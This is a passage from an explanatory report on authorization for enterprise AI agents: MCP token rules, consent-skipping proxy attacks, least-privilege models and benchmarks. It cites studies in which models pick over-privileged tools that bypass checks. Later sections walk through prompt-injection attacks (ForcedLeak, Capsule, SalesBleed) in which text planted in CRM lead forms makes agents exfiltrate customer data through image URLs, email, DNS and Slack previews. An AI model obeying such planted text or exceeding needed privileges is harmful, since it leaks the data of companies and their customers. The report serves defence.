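After the finance server receives a valid token from the clerk's client, it still has to call the finance system's API. Copying the clerk's token into the new request would be easiest for the developer, but MCP forbids this practice, called token passthrough. A server may accept only tokens that an authorization server issued for it, and it may not pass on any others.

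Model Context Protocol's security guidance gives several reasons. If the API accepts the clerk's token directly, anyone who obtains that token can call the API and bypass the MCP server's controls, such as a limit on the number of calls or a tool design that leaves out bank details. Someone who has stolen a token elsewhere can also send requests through a server that forwards tokens without examining them. The logs become unreliable too, because the finance system may record the MCP server's requests as coming from the clerk's application. The MCP server, in turn, may be unable to read tokens that another service issued, and so can't tell its callers apart. The finance system's developers may also assume that the MCP server has validated the token, when nobody has.

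The alternative is to obtain a second token for the API, so that each token works in only one place. Kumar and colleagues do this with token exchange. Their software submits the token from the user's existing login and receives one for the downstream system, still in the user's name, without opening the browser again.

Many business systems do not support token exchange, and a developer connecting to one may fall back on a service account. A clerk then logs in and approves the consent screen, but the ledger still records the payment under the service account's name, `svc-payables`. A company evaluating an MCP server should therefore make a test payment and check whose name appears in the finance system's log.

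### A consent screen the attacker can skip

Some MCP servers, which the protocol's documentation calls proxy servers, obtain the second token by sending the user through the other system's own login. The proxy uses a single client ID with the finance system for all the MCP clients that connect through it, which allows a new form of Hardy's confused deputy.

Suppose the clerk has already connected Claude through such a proxy and clicked "Allow" on the finance system's consent screen. The finance system then stored a cookie in the clerk's browser so that the screen would not appear again. An attacker registers a new client with the proxy, gives the attacker's website as its return address, and sends the clerk a link. When the clerk clicks it, the finance system finds the cookie, matches it to the proxy's client ID and skips the consent screen. The proxy sends a code to the attacker's website,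 and the attacker exchanges it for a token that works in the clerk's name.

The attack requires four conditions at once:

- The proxy uses one fixed client ID with the other system's authorization server.
- The proxy lets MCP clients register themselves.
- The authorization server remembers the user's consent in a cookie.
- The proxy does not get the user's consent for each client before forwarding the request.

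The remedy removes the last of these. Before it redirects the browser, the proxy must show its own consent page, naming the client, the scopes and the address that will receive the code. It must store the user's answer for that client and reject any return address that differs from the registered one. It must set the cookie that tracks the login only after the user approves, because otherwise a crafted link could skip the new page as well. The clerk in the example would then see an unfamiliar application asking for access to the finance system, but the attacker would still get in if the clerk approved the request.

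The move away from dynamic registration probably won't end this attack. An attacker can publish a metadata document as easily as any other developer, and the finance system would still receive only the proxy's client ID. Users still need to consent to each client under either method.

### The company's login service decides

Individual consent suits people connecting their own accounts but works badly in a company. New employees have to approve one server after another, the security team has no central control over these approvals, and someone can connect a personal account to a work tool by mistake. An optional extension, Enterprise-Managed Authorization, moves the decision to the company's identity provider. It became stable on June 18, 2026, according to mcp.directory's *MCP Enterprise-Managed Authorization, Explained (2026)*.

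The clerk logs in to the host through the identity provider in the morning, and the host keeps the resulting ID token, a signed statement of who logged in. When the agent first needs the finance server, the client sends the ID token back to the identity provider and asks for permission to use that server. The identity provider checks the request against the company's policy, which might allow only members of the accounts payable group to use the server. If the policy allows the request, the identity provider returns an Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant (ID-JAG), a signed statement that this user may reach this server through this application. The client sends the ID-JAG to the finance server's authorization server, which verifies it and returns an ordinary access token. The clerk sees no consent screen for the finance server.

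Model Context Protocol's *Identity assertion* gives an example for the official Python library in which Alice can use an application called `finance-agent`. Each ID-JAG is valid for five minutes, and the authorization server accepts it only once. The server takes the scopes from the ID-JAG, not from the client's request, because a client could request any scope. It also checks that the ID-JAG names the application presenting it.

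The finance server's authorization server can still refuse an ID-JAG from the identity provider, or grant less access than the ID-JAG allows, under the technical standard behind the extension, *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant* (Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell, 2026). That standard was still a working draft of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) in May 2026, so the stable MCP extension depends on a text that could change.

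When an administrator revokes an employee's access, an access token that the client already holds will generally keep working until it expires, which takes up to five minutes in the Python example. Model Context Protocol's *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* therefore overstates slightly when it states that revocation takes effect immediately. The example issues no refresh token, a longer-lasting credential for obtaining new access tokens, so the client has to return to the identity provider each time. An authorization server that did issue refresh tokens could let a dismissed employee's agent continue for much longer.

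Most systems of record lacked early support. Model Context Protocol's launch announcement names Okta as the first identity provider, Anthropic's Claude products and VS Code as clients, and seven services with compatible servers: Asana, Atlassian, Canva, Figma, Granola, Linear and Supabase. None of the seven is a payroll, accounting or CRM product.

The extension controls who may reach a server but cannot check whether a particular call is sensible, so it would not stop a payment that resulted from prompt injection.

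### Callers with no user behind them

Enterprise-Managed Authorization requires an employee to log in, but an automated overnight job has no one to log in. Kumar and colleagues describe a production gateway that sits between agents and dozens of MCP servers and handles calls from both employees and automated jobs. In their Office 365 example, an employee who asks for a summary of unread mail must see only their own mailbox, while a nightly program that compiles the team's calendar runs under a service account. Separate servers would double the work, so one server handles both and uses the token to determine whether the caller is an employee or a program.

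The gateway never lets an unattended program obtain a token in a person's name. It allows only users to log in through a browser and give consent, and only programs to use client credentials. Without that separation, a configuration mistake could let the calendar program read someone's mail as that person.

The case is harder when a person makes the request but the system behind the server accepts only a service account. The gateway identifies the person, checks whether they are entitled to use that account, and only then attaches the account's credential. Without this check, everyone who could reach the tool would gain all of the account's rights. The gateway logs both identities, but the system behind the server logs only the service account, so an investigator would need the gateway's log to identify the person.

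If the downstream system supports delegation, the gateway uses tokens that name both the user and the agent, as in the example above. When the agent calls another agent, each one adds a level to the `act` field, and the final token lists the whole chain.

The paper is an experience report and gives no figures for errors or incidents before and after the change. Its login method for unattended programs also looks dated. They log in to the gateway with an account name and password, through an OAuth method that OAuth 2.1 leaves out. A company that copies the design should use client credentials for these logins too.

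### An email address as proof of identity

All these arrangements depend on correctly matching a caller to an account. ServiceNow, whose platform many companies use for IT support and staff requests, got this wrong in 2025. Aaron Costello of the security company AppOmni found that an outsider with no account could impersonate any user of an affected ServiceNow installation. AppOmni named the flaw BodySnatcher (CVE-2025-12420). The attack used an interface that ServiceNow provides for external chatbots and agents, and did not involve MCP.

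Two mistakes made the impersonation possible. ServiceNow's AI agent product came with new connections for outside agents, and the secret protecting them was identical in every customer's installation, so anyone who learned it could connect to any affected customer's installation. The connections then matched the caller to a user account by email address alone, without requiring a password or second factor or using the customer's own login service.

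AppOmni considered the risk from these two mistakes alone fairly small, because an attacker could message support staff in an administrator's name but could not read the reply. The risk became serious because ServiceNow had given every customer of the product a sample agent that could create records in any table. In AppOmni's demonstration, an outsider posing as an administrator got this agent to create an account with full administrator rights. The attack could work even if the customer had not put the agent to use, since an attacker could run any active agent this way if the impersonated user had the necessary permissions.

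AppOmni reported the flaw on October 23, 2025. ServiceNow updated most of the installations it hosts on October 30 and gave patches to customers who run the software themselves. It also removed the sample agent. The fixes are in versions 5.1.18 and 5.2.19 of Now Assist AI Agents and versions 3.15.2 and 4.0.4 of the Virtual Agent API. MITRE's *CVE-2025-12420* (2026), the public record of the flaw, dates from January 12, 2026 and gives a critical severity score of 9.3 out of 10. The Hacker News (2026), covering ServiceNow's disclosure, reported no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw. The US cybersecurity agency CISA also entered "none" under exploitation in that record on January 14.

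AppOmni, which sells security for products like ServiceNow's, calls BodySnatcher the most severe AI-driven vulnerability found so far. Relying on a shared secret and trusting an email address are old mistakes, though, and the AI agent added very broad write access. ServiceNow's permission checks offered no protection because the platform treated the outsider as the administrator. Enterprise-Managed Authorization also lets a server use an email address to find an account that existed before the company adopted the extension. There, the identity provider signs the statement containing the address, whereas in BodySnatcher the caller simply supplied the address.

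### What NIST has produced so far

A post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), based on public comments, describes many of the risky practices around agents as "the same issues that have plagued identity management systems for decades".

Those comments responded to a concept paper from February 2026. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, ask whether an agent's identity should be permanent or last for a single task, how an agent can prove its authority for a specific action, and how to tie that action to the person who approved it. They propose to build on existing standards, including MCP, OAuth, SPIFFE (which gives running programs cryptographic identities) and SCIM (which creates and removes accounts across many systems). The project would at first cover only agents inside an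 organisation, so it would exclude a supplier's agent that contacts the accounts department on its own initiative.

The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, an Identiverse conference session description. NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, has since published a summary of the responses and now takes feedback continuously. But its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still lists the status as "Soliciting Comments". (The page uses "SI", for "Super Intelligence", in place of "AI".) The practice guide that the concept paper proposed, with worked examples from commercial products, has not yet appeared, so a finance department setting up agents now has to rely on OAuth, the MCP rules and its identity provider's guidance.

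Booth and colleagues also ask how a company can limit an agent to the rights its task needs when nobody can fully predict which actions the task will involve. Even a token that correctly names both the clerk and the agent does not solve this problem, because the clerk may be entitled to do far more than pay this week's invoices.

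## How much an agent is allowed to do

An agent paying three invoices needs only a small part of the access a company usually gives it. The principle of least privilege is that a person or program should have only the access its job requires. To apply it to an agent, a company has to know what the agent can do now and how much of that the task needs.

### Effective and excess authority

The finance system makes a payment for an agent only if four conditions hold. The account must have the right to make it, the token must carry a scope that covers it, the MCP server must have a tool that can request it, and no policy in force may forbid it. The agent's effective authority is the overlap of the four:

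```
effective authority = account rights ∩ token scopes ∩ tool operations ∩ policy
excess authority    = effective authority − what the task needs
```

Each set contains pairs of an operation and a record, such as "pay INV-881". Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, use the same kind of pairs to define effective authority, which covers everything the agent can cause to happen, directly or through any credential or tool server it can reach. Suppose the clerk's host can also open a terminal, and an administrator's password is in a file on the same machine. The agent then has a second route to the ledger, and the company must work out the overlap for each route and combine the results.

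Policy here means rules that software enforces, such as an approval limit in the finance system. An instruction to pay only one supplier does not reduce the agent's authority, because the model might not follow it.

Excess authority is harder to calculate, because someone has to know what the task needs. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) questions whether a task always has a single smallest set of permissions. For instance, an agent could confirm a supplier's bank account by reading either the supplier record or last month's payment file, and neither permission is clearly smaller.

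### Three credentials for the same invoices

The numbers in this example are invented. A company has 6,000 open invoices from 1,200 suppliers. Five are from supplier S-2041, and three of those are due this week, so the clerk's task needs three payments. The table counts only operations that change a record.

| Credential | Account rights | After token scopes | After available tools | After policy | Excess |
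|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared service account | 13,200 | 13,200 | 7,200 | 7,200 | 7,197 |
| Clerk's delegated token | 580 | 500 | 500 | 500 | 497 |
| Token for one supplier and one task | 580 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 0 |

The service account can pay or delete any open invoice and change any supplier's bank details. Its token carries every scope, but the MCP server has no tool for deleting invoices, which rules out 6,000 operations. The clerk can pay 500 invoices and edit the contact details of 80 suppliers, but the delegated token covers only payments. The third token also acts for the clerk but works only for S-2041 and expires when the task ends. A policy against paying invoices before the week they are due rules out the last two operations.

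An agent with no excess authority can still do damage. The table lists paying INV-881 as one operation regardless of the amount, so the agent could enter $42,000 for a $4,200 invoice unless the finance system compares the two amounts. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) therefore defines least privilege at five levels: which tools the agent can see, whether the current step needs the chosen tool, what values go into the call, how much data comes back, and how much authority a second agent receives.

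### Does an agent with its user's rights add any risk?

An agent limited to the clerk's delegated token may still add risk, even though it can't do anything the clerk couldn't. The clerk could already pay all 500 invoices, and the company accepted that risk when it assigned the role.

The argument is correct about permissions, but risk also depends on how likely someone is to misuse a permission and how much damage follows before anyone notices. People leave most of their permissions unused. Parkinson and colleagues cite a 2023 Microsoft analysis in which identities on several cloud platforms used 1% of the permissions they held. A payables clerk probably uses a larger share, but may never have opened the screen for paying foreign suppliers. An agent may have the tool for those payments in its list from the first day.

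Agents also work faster than people. A clerk who started paying the wrong invoices might get through sixty in a day, and a colleague could notice before the next morning. An agent could schedule all 500 within minutes. Conventional payment software is just as fast, but it follows fixed rules that somebody has tested. A limit on payments per hour would remove much of the speed difference between agents and clerks.

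Limiting an agent's speed does not address the risk of it combining separate systems in one context. Willison (2025), in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*, uses the term "lethal trifecta" for an agent that has access to private data, reads text from strangers and can send information out. Parkinson and colleagues describe a case in which an instruction planted in a public code repository got an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish their contents. The user was entitled to read the private repositories and write to the public one, so every action would have passed a check against the user's rights.

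That case also shows the most serious objection, which is that an outsider can influence how the agent uses its rights. Fraudsters deceive clerks too, but they have to deceive each one separately, and a clerk who receives an odd request can phone the supplier. One planted message could affect every agent that reads it. If only the clerk could direct the agent, unused rights and speed would matter much less, because the remaining danger would be the agent's own mistakes. As it is, a stranger could try to misuse the clerk's rights over the 497 unneeded payments. Delegated rights are still a large improvement on the service account, and a company should treat them as an upper limit for the agent.

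### Why business permissions are so broad

An administrator usually writes a role for a job, which covers many tasks. The payables role has to include whatever a clerk may need at month-end or while a colleague is on holiday, and removing a right risks stopping someone's work. Scopes are also broad, because the vendor defines one list for all its customers and can't know that a particular company wants a scope limited to supplier S-2041.

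Parkinson and colleagues give the example of an agent asked to summarise the open issues in one repository on GitHub, the code-hosting service, which takes two read-only tools. If the user connects the agent with an older type of GitHub token carrying the `repo` scope, it gets roughly 40 tools, including 16 that can change data, and they work on every repository the user can access. A newer token limited to reading that one repository would have prevented the leak described above. But the user's next request might be to fix a failing build, which requires write access, so people choose the broad token to avoid repeating the setup.

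Model Context Protocol's security guidance recommends starting with scopes that allow only low-risk reading. When the agent first attempts an action that needs more access, the server rejects the request and identifies the missing scope, and the client requests a token with broader access. A clerk might therefore approve reading at the start and payments later.

Other parts of the guidance work against this. If the server's first refusal names no scopes, the client should request every scope the server publishes, because a general-purpose client can't judge which ones it needs. The guidance describes this as consistent with least privilege, since the user and the authorization server can still decide what to grant. In practice, a clerk who wants the invoices paid is unlikely to study the list. When a client asks for a token with wider access, it should also include all the scopes it requested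 before, so its requests tend to grow.

Developers add to the problem by requesting more access than their software uses. *MAP* (Ma, Dai and colleagues, 2026) examined 254 public MCP servers for SQL databases. It classified both the access requested in each server's setup instructions and the operations in its code as reading, writing or administration. For 207 servers (81.5%), the instructions requested a higher class of access than the code used. The instructions for 47 servers requested a superuser account or all privileges, although 31 of those servers only read and inserted data. The comparison leaves out queries that a model writes while the server is running, so it may overstate the excess for servers with a general query tool. A company can also ignore the instructions and supply an account with less access.

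Row-level and field-level rules can narrow a broad role without requiring a new scope for every supplier. A row-level rule limits which records an account can reach. If clerks may see only their own suppliers, a request for all invoices under the account `clerk-1187` returns only those from suppliers assigned to that clerk. A field-level rule limits access to part of a record, so the clerk might be allowed to read a supplier's bank account number but not change it.

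These rules apply whichever tool the agent uses, as long as its requests pass through the software that enforces them. They depend on the identity sent with each request, so if ten clerks' agents share an account, that account must have access to every record any of them may need.

### The Supabase demonstration

Some credentials are exempt from row-level rules. In 2025, researchers at General Analysis demonstrated the risk with a database hosted by Supabase. A developer asked a coding assistant, connected to the database through MCP, to list the latest support tickets. According to the passage Willison quotes, the assistant used a credential called `service_role`, which bypasses all row-level security. One ticket contained instructions from an attacker posing as a customer. The assistant could follow them and copy private data into a text field the attacker could read.

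Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) disputed that MCP bypasses row-level security, saying the rules "remain fully enforced". It conceded that an MCP server may run with higher privileges and that this one did. Both accounts can be true because the rules were in place but did not apply to the server's credential. Supabase also said no customer had reported a data leak through MCP.

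The credential determined how much the attacker could get. If the assistant had used a support employee's account, subject to row-level rules, the same ticket could have exposed only what that employee was allowed to see. That might still include many customers' messages, but not the whole database.

Supabase offers three settings that limit what the server can do. One makes it read-only, another restricts it to a single project, and a third switches off groups of tools. If a user leaves out the project setting, the server can reach every project in the organization, according to Supabase's documentation. Read-only mode would have stopped the assistant from writing the data into the ticket. But an agent with an email tool could still have emailed the data out, and Supabase warns that hidden instructions can expose data even in read-only mode. Its main advice is never to connect an agent directly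 to production data, the live data a business runs on. A software developer can follow that advice by using a test database, but the clerk can't, because paying a supplier means changing the live ledger.

### When a weaker tool would do

A company may give an agent both a narrow tool and a powerful one that can do the same job. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tests which one models choose. Its benchmark, ToolPrivBench, has 544 simulated scenarios, each with six tools that can complete the task, three of them ordinary and three with more privilege than necessary. In one scenario, an agent has to change an employee's manager in the staff records. An ordinary tool makes the change through the HR system, with its checks and audit log, while a more powerful one writes directly to the database and skips the checks.

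In Yang and colleagues' test, the first call to each ordinary tool fails with a temporary error, and a second call would succeed. They counted how often an agent used a powerful tool before trying all three ordinary ones. Six of the eleven models did so in more than 30% of scenarios, and the small model Qwen3-8B had the highest rate, at 64.9%. GPT-5.2 did so in 53 scenarios, immediately in five, after trying one ordinary tool in 13 and after trying two in 35. General safety training did not reliably help. It made one model much more likely to refuse harmful requests but raised its rate of unnecessary privilege use from 50.4% to 60.7%.

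Training aimed at this behaviour worked better, reducing Qwen3-8B's rate to 27.0% and lowering its scores on tests of general knowledge and mathematics by less than one point. The smaller Qwen3-4B lost about three points on a test of choosing tools. These tests of general ability don't measure how many office tasks the retrained models would leave unfinished.

Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, did measure unfinished tasks. They ran the same 544 scenarios on eight models and added a note to each tool's description, such as "administer, cost 8/10". The notes reduced early use of powerful tools by up to 19.3 percentage points. On four models, though, they mostly changed the order of events. The agent tried all three ordinary tools once, met three temporary errors, and then used a powerful tool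 anyway. An instruction to prefer the least privilege and retry at the same level helped more, and combining it with the notes gave these results:

| Model | Used a powerful tool | Completed the task | Completed it without a powerful tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 77.2% → 39.3% | 96.0% → 90.4% | 18.8% → 51.1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 87.3% → 57.0% | 92.8% → 87.7% | 5.5% → 30.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 16.0% → 2.4% | 66.9% → 68.2% | 50.9% → 65.8% |
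| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.9% → 3.3% | 19.9% → 23.3% | 11.9% → 20.0% |

Qwen3.5 and Kimi failed about five more tasks in every hundred as a result. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely used a powerful tool, but it usually stopped after three errors and reported the problem, leaving the work to a person. With the instruction alone, it completed 32.0% of tasks.

The benchmark makes every ordinary tool fail at first, so these rates would be too high for a company whose systems usually work. When nothing failed, two of the smaller models used a powerful tool in only 6% to 8% of scenarios. Vendors have since released newer models. A company still has good reason to remove powerful tools that a task doesn't need, because even with both the notes and the instruction, Qwen3.5 used one in 39.3% of scenarios.

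### Permissions that follow the task

Instead of giving an agent broad standing access, permissions can be decided as the work proceeds. The simplest method is to ask the user each time, but people tire of prompts. Anthropic found that users of its coding agent approved 93% of them (cited by Parkinson and colleagues). Users may also choose "always allow", which *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) criticises because the permission attaches to a tool and outlasts the situation in which the user gave it. Someone who always allows a search tool while working in a sales folder has also allowed it to search their home folder.

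In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025; IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy 2026), Wu, Yang and colleagues tried to predict whether a user would let an agent share data. They asked 205 people whether an imaginary assistant could share particular data with particular tools. The researchers then combined a language model that used each person's earlier answers with a system that used the answers of similar people.

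The predictor was right 85.1% of the time when it had to decide every request, but it granted 15.2% of the requests that users would have refused. Its accuracy rose to 94.4% when it decided only the 25.9% of requests it was most confident about and left the rest to the user. The test used only answers of "always share" or "never share" and left out people who wanted the assistant to ask again, so it doesn't show how the predictor handles undecided users.

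Predicting what data people will agree to share is different from limiting access to what a task needs, since 97% of participants shared more data than necessary at least once. The study also covered personal data, such as travel plans and tax details, and did not test whether an agent should change a company's records.

In *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), a language model reads the user's request and writes a policy that lists the permitted tools and the values allowed in each call. For the clerk, the first policy might allow a search for S-2041's invoices. Once the agent has found three that are due, the model can propose a rule allowing payment of those three. Ordinary software checks every call against the current policy and blocks any call that matches no rule.

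A separate program uses formal logic to compare each proposed policy with the previous one. If the new policy only removes permissions, it takes effect immediately. If it adds any, someone or something has to approve it. A planted email might lead the model to propose a policy that allows paying another supplier, but the comparison would identify that as an added permission.

On AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants malicious instructions in simulated office and banking tasks, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%. On a second benchmark, ASB, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Both results assume a careless user who approves every addition to the policies. When a person reviewed the policies on AgentDojo, no attack succeeded. The main tests used GPT-4o, an old model, but Progent also lowered the rate for Claude Sonnet 4 from 6.8% to 0.5%.

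Shi and colleagues report little or no loss in completed tasks. Only 6% of policy updates added permissions and so needed approval, though a task with many updates could still produce several prompts. For the clerk, some prompts would be unavoidable because the agent has to read the invoices before anyone can know which payments to allow. Permission to make those payments must therefore be added after the agent has read the invoices, when a planted instruction could already have taken effect.

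Elastic least privilege, the October 2026 proposal by Parkinson and colleagues, puts a price on authority. An agent starts with a small baseline and can borrow more for a limited time, up to a maximum that its owner has set. The borrowed authority uses up a budget that refills gradually. In their example, reading has a weight of 1, writing 3 and administration 9. The cost per minute, leaving out a surcharge for repeated requests, is:

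```
cost = (sum of the weights of borrowed permissions) ÷ (1 − p)
```

Here *p* measures how close the agent is to a forbidden combination. One such combination is a slightly wider form of Willison's trifecta: untrusted input, sensitive data, and the ability to change something or communicate outside. An agent with one of the three has *p* = 1/3, so borrowing a read permission uses 1.5 units of its budget a minute. If it also borrows a write permission that adds a second element, it uses up (1 + 3) ÷ (1/3), or 12, units a minute. The system refuses any request that would complete the combination, however much budget remains.

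The agent can see these prices and return permissions early. In a simulated build repair, an agent that read the code first and borrowed write access for only six minutes spent 93 units, compared with 240 for borrowing both read and write access for twenty minutes. In a simulated attack, the agent gained read access to eight private repositories before its budget ran short. The owner then received a single request for access to 22 more, which would have looked odd from an agent that was supposed to be summarising issues.

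These figures come from a simulation with parameters chosen to illustrate the idea, so they are not evidence of how many tasks the system would block. The study of privilege notes suggests that visible prices would influence some models, but it did not test an enforced budget. The ban on combining all three elements would be a particular problem in accounts payable, because to pay an ordinary invoice the clerk's agent reads emails from outsiders, handles confidential supplier data and changes the ledger. Parkinson and colleagues would allow an exception if the owner approves each use, or a separate session that receives only cleaned-up data. Under the first option, the company would again have to ask a person before each payment.

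## Instructions hidden in business records

The clerk's agent reads emails from people outside the company, and much of what the company keeps in its systems of record also comes from outside. With Salesforce's Web-to-Lead feature, a company can put a form on its public website, and whatever a visitor types there goes into the CRM as a lead, the record of a possible customer. Customers write support tickets, suppliers write the notes on invoices, and job applicants write the CVs in the HR system. A company needs this text to do business and has to accept it from people who have no account and whom nobody has vetted.

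Once saved, the text sits next to what employees have entered. A salesperson who opens a lead knows that a stranger filled in the description, but an agent receives it as one more piece of text in a tool result. The text also stays in the system. Antipov (2026) describes one attack on Salesforce's agents in *Один вредоносный лид против всей CRM* and notes that a planted lead gets another chance to work every time someone asks about it.

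### Why a model confuses records with requests

A language model takes its input as a single sequence of tokens. The host marks which parts came from the user and which came from a tool, and providers train their models to follow the user's instructions over any in a tool result. But the marks are part of the same sequence, and the preference is a learned tendency that no separate mechanism enforces.

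Databases once had a similar problem. Programs used to paste a customer's input into the text of a query, so a customer could type a fragment of query language and the database would run it. Programmers solved this by sending the query and the input separately, so the database never interprets the input as a command. Language models have no equivalent safeguard, because a model has to interpret a support ticket to use it.

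Better reading would not fully solve the problem either, because outsiders often do use text to ask a company to do things. A supplier asks for payment by December 18, or a customer asks to change a delivery address, and the agent is there to act on such requests. An email with a supplier's new bank details could use the same words whether it was honest or fraudulent. To tell which it was, the agent would need to know who sent it and what that person may ask for, and it can't establish either from the text. A rule to ignore every request in an email would stop the fraud, but it would also prevent the agent from doing much of its work.

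### Valid calls that nobody entitled to make them asked for

Suppose a salesperson asks an agent to summarise a new lead, and the lead contains hidden instructions to look up other customers' deals and put them into a web address. The salesperson has logged in properly, the agent's token identifies the salesperson, and the salesperson is allowed to read those deals, so the CRM returns them. Every call passes every check, but the agent is a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler, because it is using the salesperson's access to follow instructions from a stranger who filled in a form.

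Stronger login or a more accurate token would not stop an attack that hides instructions in business records. Varonis, a data security company, makes this point about a 2025 attack on Salesforce's agents, which used "trusted infrastructure and approved workflows". The researchers had shown an agent reading records and sending them out, but not changing any, so Varonis overstates the result when it adds that the attacker gets "full control of your customer records".

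### The three conditions for data theft, and the price of removing each

An attacker can steal data this way only if the agent has access to private data, reads untrusted text and has a way to send data out. Willison calls this combination the lethal trifecta, and removing any one part prevents the theft.

A company could limit the private data exposed by giving new leads to an agent that can read only the lead it is processing. But that agent couldn't tell the salesperson whether the lead's employer is already a customer or whether a colleague spoke to the same person last month, and those two uses are among the main reasons to connect an agent to a CRM.

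A company can remove untrusted text from some forms. It could replace the free-text description with a menu of products, though it would lose whatever the visitor wanted to explain. It can't do this with support tickets or invoices, but it can at least choose which outsiders may start an agent. Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer*, about attacks on customer service agents built with Microsoft's Copilot Studio, advises against letting any incoming email trigger an agent.

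Willison thinks the agent's ability to send data out is usually the easiest condition to remove, but it is also easy to overlook. An agent can send data without an email tool. If its answer contains an image, the user's browser fetches the image from whatever address the model wrote, and that address can include a customer's name or the size of a deal. The owner of the website then reads the data in the server's log. According to Zenity, Johann Rehberger demonstrated this on a Bing agent in June 2023. Variants have since turned up in other products. Preventing this means giving up images and link previews from outside addresses, which most offices would hardly miss, whereas stopping an agent from emailing customers would disrupt a sales team much more.

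Stealing data requires all three conditions, but an attacker who wants a false payment needs only untrusted text and a tool that changes records, because no data has to be sent back to them.

### ForcedLeak

The clearest public tests of the three conditions in a system of record involve Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for building agents that work on CRM data. In September 2025 the security company Noma disclosed an Agentforce flaw it named ForcedLeak, which had a severity score of 9.4 out of 10, according to The Hacker News (2025).

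*Agentforce Web-to-Lead Vulnerability Exposed* (Martin, 2025) describes how Noma built the attack. The researchers first asked Agentforce general-knowledge questions unrelated to Salesforce data. It answered them, which suggested that it was loosely restricted. They then chose the description field in the Web-to-Lead form because it could hold long instructions. They also needed an employee to bring the planted text into the agent's context, so they devised a request about a lead that would look routine.

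Getting the data out took the most ingenuity, because Salesforce's content security policy should have blocked an image on a stranger's server. The policy listed the domains from which Salesforce's pages could load material, but one of those domains had expired, and anyone could buy it for about $5. When an employee asked about the planted lead, the agent answered the question, queried the CRM for other lead data, and put the results into the address of an image on that domain. Hackread's *ForcedLeak Flaw in Salesforce Agentforce AI Agent Exposed CRM Data* lists customer contact details, the sales pipeline and internal communications among the data at risk.

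Salesforce took back the domain and introduced an allowlist called Trusted URLs, which prevents agents from sending output to addresses the customer has not approved. Its alert described the allowlist as a control that works "after a successful prompt injection", not as a way to prevent one. A spokesperson told Martin that prompt injection "remains a complex and evolving area". The data in Noma's demonstration went to a server Noma had set up, and neither account reports a real attack.

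### Capsule's two forms

In April 2026, Capsule Security published findings on agents from two vendors. Hidden instructions entered Microsoft's Copilot Studio through a form in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing product, and entered Agentforce through a public lead form, as in ForcedLeak. Both agents then emailed out customer or lead data, according to Security Boulevard's *Microsoft and Salesforce Patch AI Agent Flaws That Could Leak Sensitive Data* (2026). An allowlist of web addresses doesn't prevent this, because it doesn't restrict whom an agent may email.

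Microsoft patched its flaw in January and gave it a public identifier, CVE-2026-21520, and a severity score of 7.5. Other coverage treats the flaw as fixed and mentions data leaving only in Capsule's tests, so the news site Claw Times's report that the patch did not fully prevent data from leaving is doubtful. Salesforce replied that it had "remediated the specific scenario described", and it made agents ask a person for confirmation before sending email, unless a customer changes the setting. Salesforce had issued neither a CVE number nor a public advisory when Capsule published.

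*Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026), an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, states that the flaws "were exploited in practice". The OECD labels that passage as AI-generated, and it probably misreports the researchers' tests as an attack. Security Boulevard describes only what attackers could have done.

### SalesBleed

Zenity Labs, the research group of another security company, reported SalesBleed to Salesforce on June 1, 2026 and published it on September 24. The attack again entered through Web-to-Lead. The agent in the test could read accounts as well as leads, so the planted text could make it retrieve existing customers' data. In the demonstration, the attack extracted company names, deal sizes and email addresses. According to Zenity's report, quoted in *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* (Poireault, 2026), the attacker "could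 have asked for anything" the agent's query tool could reach.

The Trusted URLs allowlist, which Salesforce had introduced after ForcedLeak, should have stopped the data from leaving. Zenity found that it misread some domain endings and special character sequences, so an address on an attacker's domain could get past it. As before, the agent put the data into the address of an image. Poireault describes the leak as DNS-based. Computers use DNS to look up where a domain is, and an attacker who runs the domain's DNS server can read any data included in the name. Antipov adds that Agentforce could tell the employee it had blocked the content for security reasons after the request had already gone out.

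Slack, the workplace messaging service that Salesforce owns, provided a second way to get the data out. When a link appears in a message, Slack fetches the page to build a preview, and that request carried the data. Another flaw let the agent reply in Slack threads without asking anyone or clearly showing who had triggered the reply, so an outsider could have used the company's agent to send employees a fraudulent link.

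News coverage calls SalesBleed "zero-click", meaning that nobody has to click on a link, but an employee still has to ask the agent about the lead. Sales staff are likely to do that, and Noma had already listed predictable employee questions among the causes of ForcedLeak.

Salesforce had repaired the allowlist by August 19 and finished the Slack fixes by September 21. Agents now need a person's confirmation by default before taking risky actions in Slack. 三村 (2026), in *Salesforce Agentforceの「SalesBleed」脆弱性*, reports that the published attack no longer works and that public material shows no real exploitation. The lack of known exploitation is somewhat less reassuring than it would be for stolen passwords, because the agent's queries look like normal work in the logs. But the planted lead remains in the CRM as evidence. After ForcedLeak, Noma advised companies to search their existing leads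 for text that reads like instructions, and that advice applies to SalesBleed too.

### Why the leaks came back

| Disclosure | Entry | Exit | What the vendor changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ForcedLeak (Agentforce, 2025) | Web-to-Lead form | Image on an expired trusted domain | Recovered the domain, added an allowlist |
| Capsule (Copilot Studio, 2026) | SharePoint form | Email | Patched the flaw |
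| Capsule (Agentforce, 2026) | Public lead form | Email | Added confirmation before email |
| SalesBleed (Agentforce, 2026) | Web-to-Lead form | Image address, Slack preview | Repaired the allowlist, added confirmation in Slack |

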